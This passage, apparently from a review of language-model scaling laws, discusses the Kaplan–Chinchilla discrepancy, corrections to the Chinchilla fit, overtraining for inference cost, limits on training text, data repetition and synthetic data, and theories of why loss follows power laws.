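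Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate loss curves for 20 imaginary models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, then analysed them without counting the embedding table's parameters. The best model size grew as C^0.74 with the published constants and as C^0.78 with a corrected set, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' C^0.73. They also trained five real models with at most 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table.

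Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, copied Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and corrected it one step at a time. They did more than 900 training runs on two datasets, using models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had before adjusting for batch size.

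| Set-up | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted as well | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run's length as well | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
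| Constant learning rate after warmup, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer's computation out of their compute count, which makes the count about 10% too low for the larger models in the study and about 90% too low for the smallest.

The warmup was the second problem. It lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At low budgets, a small model should have finished training before then, so it had to train on extra text to get past the warmup. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

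Finally, every update used about half a million tokens, so the smallest models got only a few hundred updates. The tuned runs used smaller batches for smaller models and adjusted the learning rate and one other setting of the training algorithm to match.

The shorter warmup and better tuning lowered the loss a lot for small budgets and very little for large ones. The original set-up had made small runs perform worse than they could have, so the trend towards larger models looked steeper than it was. The runs in the final row also didn't gradually lower the learning rate after warmup, and they still give the Chinchilla exponent. Lowering the rate improves the loss but hardly changes the best split between model size and data.

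Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap to the way parameters are counted, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments this closes between a third and a half of it. Part of the reason for the difference is that Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, a figure already adjusted for batch size, so they had a smaller gap to explain.

Pearce and Song resolved a second disagreement, about how fast loss falls with compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted fit, loss falls as C^(−0.057). In the Chinchilla formula with corrected constants, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.178). When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without an irreducible term to simulated Chinchilla curves for small models, they found that loss fell as C^(−0.069), close to Kaplan and colleagues' result.

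### Errors in the published formula

The third method had given a noticeably smaller best model than the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. The Chinchilla paper did not include its raw results, so the team, at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, to within about 0.01 nats. They left out five runs with very little text for their size and fitted the formula to the other 240:

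L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

This fits the recovered results much better than the published version, for two reasons. The Chinchilla paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped too early, because the researchers averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, and the smaller values met the program's convergence test too soon. Members of the original team confirmed this mistake. It also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the exponent was only 0.001 wide, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs.

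In the corrected fit, the best model size grows as C^0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the other two methods. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published constants implied about 70.

For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected formula recommends 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Chinchilla used. It also reduces Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.05 to 0.03 nats (a loss of 1.97 against 2.00). With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only match Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, whereas with the corrected ones it would reach 1.95, lower than Chinchilla's 1.97. The correction therefore supports the recommended split but makes the shortage of data look less severe.

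The constants remain uncertain. The standard error on the corrected B is 1,293, more than half its value, because different combinations of B and β fit the results almost equally well. The estimate of the irreducible loss also changed by 0.12 nats, more than the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

### Does 20 tokens per parameter hold up?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the Chinchilla paper. The reported parameter counts don't match the reported widths and depths of the networks. A standard formula gives counts 7.4% lower on average and up to 15.2% lower. They repeated the fit with the reported counts, the standard ones and a third set from a modified formula that reproduces most of the reported numbers. All three gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

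They then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the best ratio rise or fall with compute, depending on whether the number was positive or negative, because the addition changes a small model's count proportionally far more than a large one's. Leaving out the token table distorts the counts in a similar way, which fits Pearce and Song's explanation of Kaplan and colleagues' result. But this study reanalysed the original training runs, so it can't show whether new runs would give the same ratio.

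Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the parabola method, which Meta, DeepSeek and other developers have adopted, can give the wrong answer even on artificial data with no noise. If α and β differ, the loss curve is steeper on one side than the other, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola is slightly off the true minimum. The error grows with the range of model sizes. For the published Chinchilla constants, it is 0.3% when the sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% when they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

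That error is the same at every budget, so it doesn't change the exponent. A worse error arises when researchers misjudge where the valley is and most of their models lie on one side of it. If their guess gets worse as the budget rises, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows as they extrapolate to larger models.

Czech and colleagues tested this on Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, by recovering Meta's small training runs from a published chart. They extended the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model. The parabola method gave a best token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula. If the direct fit is right, the best split would reach the same loss with 6.5% less compute, saving about $1.4 million (90% interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million). Nobody trained a second model of that size to check. Most of the difference between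 the two methods disappeared once they removed runs that were badly centred or whose loss curves were too flat to locate a minimum.

A large error in the split wastes little compute because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. At a fixed budget, training on 60% too many tokens also means using too few parameters, so the ratio of tokens to parameters is too high by a factor of about 2.6, but this wastes only 6.5% of the budget. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore useful even if it is only roughly right.

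The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also vary. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the true values of α and β are both ⅓ and that only the coefficients A and B depend on the data and the design of the network. The best ratio would then be (B/A)³, so a 10% increase in B relative to A would raise it by 33%. Model size and data would still grow in equal proportion, each as C^0.5, which is consistent with their refit of the Chinchilla runs. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention work by DeepSeek in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio.

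### Training small models past the optimum

The Chinchilla split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, and takes no account of what the model will cost to run. At 2N operations per token, Gopher needs 560 billion for each token it reads or writes and Chinchilla 140 billion. If users will put Q tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NQ.

Training compute and inference compute are both proportional to the number of parameters, N. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla split recommends. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Sardana and Frankle used the Chinchilla constants in 2023 to study how to balance training compute against inference compute.

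Under the corrected formula, each model in the table below has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, 1.97 nats. Compute is in units of 10²³ operations, and the last column assumes that users put 10 trillion tokens through the model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 | 16.2 |
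| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 | 14.7 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 811 | 19.5 | 23.5 |

The model with 50 billion parameters takes 6% more compute to train than the one with 70 billion but 29% less for each token in use, so its total compute becomes lower after about 0.9 trillion tokens of use. The model with 35 billion reaches the lowest total of the four at about 4.8 trillion tokens. The model with 20 billion matches that model's total only after about 39 trillion, because each further cut in size requires a much larger increase in training text. By this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach the target, since its size term alone would be too large.

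These figures count an operation in use the same as one in training. The formula also leaves out memory. A smaller model needs less of it, which makes overtraining more attractive.

Czech and colleagues report that developers typically overtrain small and medium-sized models on purpose but still often train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal split. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so C = 6ND gives 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 per parameter.

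Predictions for heavily overtrained models are less reliable than those near the optimum. The largest runs behind the Chinchilla formula had 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so the table extrapolates far beyond the data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then tested how well they predicted the loss at other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, the Chinchilla formula scored 0.78 on average and Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula scored 0.50.

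*Skaling* (2026) offers a different formula that may help, combining features of the Chinchilla formula and Kaplan and colleagues' joint one. On a large set of published runs, its errors were about a third as large as the Chinchilla formula's in predictions for larger models and less than half as large in predictions for longer training. But the two formulas did about equally well in the test that extrapolated furthest. A developer who plans to train at several hundred tokens per parameter would do better to include some small runs at that ratio in the fit.

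## What happens when training text runs short

At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the amount of text needed for a compute budget C is

D = √(20C/6).

A hundred times the compute therefore needs ten times the text. The formula gives about 11 trillion tokens for the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest Llama 3 model, and about 113 trillion for a hundred times that budget. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues used this formula in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) to estimate when developers will have used all public human-written text.

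### How much text there is

The Epoch AI team started from Google's index of the web, which holds about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the team estimated that the indexed pages contain 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1,200 billion.

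Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the team counted as multiplying the stock by 2 to 5. With middle values of a fifth for the usable share and three for repetition, 510 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion, the figure in the team's 2024 summary, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes repetition, so the number of distinct, usable tokens is closer to 100 trillion.

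The estimate has changed a lot before. In 2022 the team counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. They had assumed that about half of such text had to come from sources like books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it again.

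Training sets for language models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, but the team expects the stock of text to grow by at most 10% a year. It gives an 80% chance that a single training run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 1,300 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter as in the Chinchilla split, the median moves to 2027.

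Including private messages and closed platforms might bring the total supply of human text to 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would violate people's privacy. Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

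Developers could also keep enlarging models without adding text, but the gain is limited. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that an infinitely large model trained once on a fixed amount of text would have the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained on about 7 times as much text with 56 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimated a similar limit, equivalent to roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

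### Training on the same text again

The allowance for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes through the text. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied only how many tokens were distinct. The largest model trained on 178 billion tokens. When it made four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens, its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when all 178 billion were distinct.

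To describe the results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (one fewer than the number of passes) and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before, and the formula adds up these shrinking values.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent in passes over fresh text |
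|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

In this formula, extra passes eventually become worthless but never raise the loss. In some experiments the loss did rise, for instance midway through training with 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left such rises out of the formula because they expected proper regularisation (any technique that limits overfitting) to prevent them.

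Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm in. They count every repeated token as if it were new and then add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest form is

P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with model size because a larger network has more capacity to memorise a small text. Even this version, with one extra constant, fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs better than their formula did.

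Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing the number of passes slightly faster than the number of parameters as compute grows, while Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain budget it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes. To compare the two formulas, Lovelace and colleagues trained a model according to each. The table shows their results for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, converted to loss in nats per token.

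| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Some studies had reported that larger models tolerate fewer passes, and others that size hardly matters. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, showed that the result depends on whether the amount of distinct text grows with the model. In their experiments, the extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on R × N/U, the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. If every model gets the same text, N/U rises with model size, and larger models tolerate fewer passes. With a billion distinct tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after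 about 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays constant, and the best number of passes on web text stayed near four at every size.

They also measured how much a repeated token is worth by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about 5.5 passes, so the whole run was worth 1 + 4.5/2 = 3.25 passes over fresh text. This is in the middle of the range Villalobos and colleagues had assumed, although the models in this experiment had at most 361 million parameters.

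Repeating one part of the text many times in a row before moving to the next also led to a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the same repeats over separate passes. Repetition started to hurt sooner on code than on prose. After 16 passes, a small model's loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while its loss on books had not risen.

### Unlimited compute, fixed text

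Chai and Xiong's limits on repetition depend on their choice to use none of the standard protections against overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes through the data for each.

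The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. Developers usually set it to 0.1. For the largest models the best value was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned, the loss fell steadily with model size:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

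with N in billions. The part above 3.43 halves whenever the model doubles in size. In the Chinchilla formula, the term for model size falls only as N^(−0.34).

Kim and colleagues got an even lower loss with an ensemble, in which they trained several models on the same text with different random starting values and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. They cite a theory that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful features in the data, and that separately trained networks pick up different ones.

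| Method, with 200 million distinct tokens | Lowest loss (estimated) | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, best model size | 3.75 | 1 × |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 × |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 × |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinity. Of the models Kim and colleagues trained, the best single one matched the effect of having 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five matched the effect of having 3.75 times as much.

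Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For all three methods, the lowest loss fell as the amount of text grew, with nearly the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24. Like the better network designs that Hestness and colleagues tested, regularisation and ensembling seem to lower the loss curve without making it steeper. However, each curve is based on only four dataset sizes, and Kim and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

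Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. The team avoided this with distillation, in which the ensemble generates text and a single new model trains on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model had 300 million parameters and a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant P in their penalty by about 70%, which may explain why weight decay matters so much here.

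Strong weight decay also reversed a finding, reported by several teams, that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, beat ordinary next-token models when text is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the finding with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Adding the hidden-token task to ordinary training still helped a little, which the team estimates was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much text.

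Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the Chinchilla formula. It adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In their runs, having less text raised the loss more for larger models, so a formula for scarce data has to let the effect of data depend on model size.

### Filtering and choosing text

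Tokens also differ in quality. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment by Marion and others that started with web text from Common Crawl. Ordinary filters cut it to 20% of its original size. The researchers then ranked the remaining text by several measures of quality and got the best model by discarding half of it. Adding the rejected text seemed no better than repeating the best tenth.

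Selection helped less than tripling the dataset did, and in another study it helped about as much as adding 20% more text. Villalobos and colleagues therefore don't expect selection to relieve a shortage much. They suggest that the gain is limited by how much of the text was hurting training.

If filtering makes every token worth k times as much, the data term in the loss becomes B/(kD)^β. This term is smaller by the same factor at every dataset size, so the curve shifts without changing its slope. The curve would become steeper only if the benefit of filtering grew with the dataset. Telling these two cases apart requires measuring the gain at more than one dataset size.

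The best filter also depends on the compute budget, because a stricter one leaves less text and forces more repetition. Suppose a strict filter keeps 10% of a trillion tokens and a loose one keeps 40%. In a training run of 400 billion tokens, the strict filter means four passes over 100 billion tokens, which is equivalent to 372 billion fresh tokens under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The loose filter supplies 400 billion fresh tokens, so the strict one is better if its tokens are at least 8% more valuable. In a run of 1.6 trillion tokens, the strict filter means 16 passes and the loose one four, so the strictly filtered tokens have to be at least 42% more valuable for the strict filter to be better.

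Developers would like to choose between datasets by training small models on each. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. A law appeared with 64 combinations, but it predicted larger models accurately only with 256. A quick comparison of two datasets on small models may therefore reflect luck with the settings more than the quality of the text.

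Loss is also an unreliable way to compare datasets, because when models are trained on different data, the one with the lower loss on some test text isn't necessarily more capable. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this holds only for models trained on the same data. They expect research on data to need different methods from the ones they propose for research on model design.

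Text of a different kind can help too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could double the effective number of tokens, even though they tested the models only on natural-language tasks.

### Text written by models

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. This text can relieve a shortage of training data only if new models learn something from it.

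Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text and rewrites of that text. They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, and they tuned the mixture of originals and rewrites. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, even though the rewrites do not closely resemble that text. They estimate that having 1.48 times as much real text would give the same gain. The loss had almost stopped falling by 32 rewrites per document.

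Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadocument" raised this to 1.64 times. The best method reached 1.80 times by cutting each document into pieces and having the larger model write reasoning that leads from each piece to the next. Average scores on three benchmarks rose by 5% with simple rewrites and 9% with the inserted reasoning.

Some of this gain may come from the larger model's own training. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the text in this experiment, so the rewrites can contain knowledge that the 200 million tokens lack. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation. Their 2025 study had used no outside model. A model with 300 million parameters generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on a mix of that text and the real text. The new model clearly did better than the first and matched the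 loss of 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. Unlike rewriting, though, this method gave no further benefit when combined with ensembling.

Mixing in real text was essential. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. With each round, the text became more uniform and less realistic, and adding more data brought smaller improvements. This failure is known as model collapse. Keeping human text in the mixture reduces the problem. Generated data has worked best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, coding and games.

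Altering text can also do harm when there is no shortage. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, so that the model never saw the same sequence twice. This raised the loss with up to four passes but lowered it by 0.15 bits per byte with 16, because by then the model was overfitting badly and the variation reduced the overfitting.

### What counts as more data

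The Chinchilla formula represents the amount of data as a single number, D, because every token is new and comes from the same source. When text is repeated or comes from different sources, the effective amount of data also depends on the model and the training method. Researchers therefore convert each gain into the amount of fresh text that would have produced it. This conversion needs a well-tuned baseline, as the reversal of the result on diffusion models shows, and it applies only to the test text used to measure the loss.

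These factors also show how much further balanced scaling could go on a fixed stock of text. Since the text needed grows as the square root of compute, making text k times as effective allows k² times the compute. The 1.80-fold gain from synthetic megadocuments would allow 3.2 times the compute, and the 5.17-fold gain from weight decay and ensembling would allow 27 times. According to Kim and colleagues' 2025 study, pre-training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, megadocuments would postpone a shortage by about ten months, and weight decay and ensembling would postpone it by a little over two years. Both estimates assume that the gains persist at a far larger scale. The 2025 experiments used at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what the largest Llama 3 model trained on, and the megadocument experiments used 200 million.

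## Why loss follows power laws, and what further gains cost

Kaplan and colleagues found their formulas by fitting curves, without a solid theory to explain them. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of the power law. Most relate its exponent to something they can check separately, such as the geometry of the data or the strength of correlations between words.

### Dividing up a space of features

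Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from a textbook problem in approximation. Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d variables. It divides the space of inputs into small cells and fits a linear piece in each. The number of cells is roughly the number of parameters, N. Halving the width of the cells takes twice as many of them in one dimension, four times as many in two, and 2^d times as many in d, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). A linear piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the cell's width, and the loss grows as the square of that miss. The reducible loss therefore falls as the fourth power of the width:

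L − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d).

A passage of text has an enormous number of variables, but only some features help to predict the next token. Sharma and Kaplan assume that these features occupy a space of much lower dimension, d, called the data manifold. The theory would explain why the power laws extend so far. If d is 50, halving the width of the cells takes about 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, so all the models trained so far cover only a modest change in resolution.

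To test the formula, they trained small networks to imitate another network with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's last layer, and found it close to 4 divided by the exponent. The formula also fitted a small image classifier well. For language, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in a small GPT-2 model was at least 90.

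The theory allows for this, because 4/d is only the lowest exponent to expect, and a function with a simple structure is easier to learn. But this means a dimension of 90 implies only that the exponent is at least 0.044. The formula also concerns the reducible loss, for which the corrected Chinchilla fit gives an exponent of 0.348. That exponent would correspond to a dimension of about 11, so the mismatch is larger than it first appeared. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of only about 7 when they used tokens from one continuous passage, which suggests that a single number may not describe text well.

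*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the argument to data. As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data, and the error shrinks with it. The relation between exponent and dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than in artificial tasks. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent, but merging their labels into broader categories did not, which fits the idea that the structure of the inputs determines the exponent.

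They also described a regime in which the exponent is 1 regardless of the data. If the model is fixed and the dataset becomes very large, the loss approaches its limit as 1/D, because the remaining difference comes from random variation that averages out. Likewise, if the dataset is fixed and the model becomes very wide, the loss approaches its limit as 1/width. We therefore can't infer anything about the structure of the data from an exponent near 1.

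### Learning skills in order of frequency

Zipf's law is the observation that the second most common word in a language occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that the skills needed to predict text follow a similar pattern. Say the k-th most common skill matters for a fraction

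p_k = c × k^(−(1+α))

of all tokens. A network learns the skills in order of frequency, and each missing skill adds a fixed amount b to the loss on every token that needs it. After n skills, the remaining excess loss is

b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ b × c × ∫ k^(−(1+α)) dk from n to infinity = (b × c/α) × n^(−α).

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. The last skill it learns is the one for which D × p_n equals that number, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

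Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed this pattern. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly and stayed close to the predicted power laws.

Real language models match the derivation less well. It implies a smaller exponent for data than for model size, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size. With the corrected Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348, the derivation gives a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366.

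Michaud and colleagues also tried to count the skills directly in Pythia, a family of open models. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients, on the assumption that the model predicted them in similar ways. Their measured exponent of 0.083 for model size implies that a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of −1.083. They found a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The predicted slope falls within that uncertainty, but so would the slope implied by any exponent between 0.04 and 0.44.

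The loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on many skills at once, though they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The two explanations may be compatible. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) proposed a model of the data that matches the theory of separate skills in one limiting case, while in another regime the loss depends on how finely the network can approximate the data.

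### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in space. The length of the list is the network's width. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the width is at most a few thousand, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that much of the loss comes from these overlaps, because a signal for one token leaks into others. If many directions are spread as evenly as possible through m dimensions, where m is the width, their average squared overlap is about 1/m. This part of the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves it.

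They tested the idea on a simple network that compresses a list of features into a smaller set of m numbers and then reconstructs it. When the network represented only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. When it represented nearly all the features using the same m numbers, which is known as strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different frequency distributions. It fell faster only if the frequencies were very uneven.

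Across four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1. But the simple network has no layers that process text, and in real model families depth grows with width, so the fit cannot separate their effects. The theory also has no formula for how loss depends on data. Liu and colleagues note that models above 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, where overlap between directions should matter less.

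### Tests from 2026

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two measurements. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they fitted as n^(−β). Any correlation estimated from D tokens has random noise of about 1/√D, so a model can learn only from correlations stronger than that. The longest useful distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). The other measurement is how much a longer context helps. They fitted the remaining uncertainty about the next token as n^(−γ), measured above its floor. Combining the two gives

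L − L∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The loss curves of small transformers trained on each dataset matched these predictions within the margin of error, even though the team had not adjusted any constants to fit them.

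This is the most direct prediction of an exponent for real text so far. It still depends partly on training, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, though several kinds of network gave similar values. The useful distance in their largest runs was only a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether the formula holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

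Other work suggests that loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links, then trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks along the links. Neither the links nor the walks have a power law in their statistics, and the separate points form no obvious manifold to divide into cells. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the results far better than exponential curves did.

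The exponents are much higher than for ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show that language scales for the same reason. Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. The size exponent was 0.98 for text generated only from the frequencies of token pairs, 0.55 for text written by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for real text. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41.

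Liu and Gore nevertheless give reasons why large language models should share fixed exponents, which they call universality. They add two mechanisms to the one for width. As a model's predictions become confident, the gradients shrink, so the loss falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Successive layers also make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so another part of the loss falls as 1/depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so 1/width is proportional to N^(−1/3). When the data exponent is also ⅓ and compute is divided evenly, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

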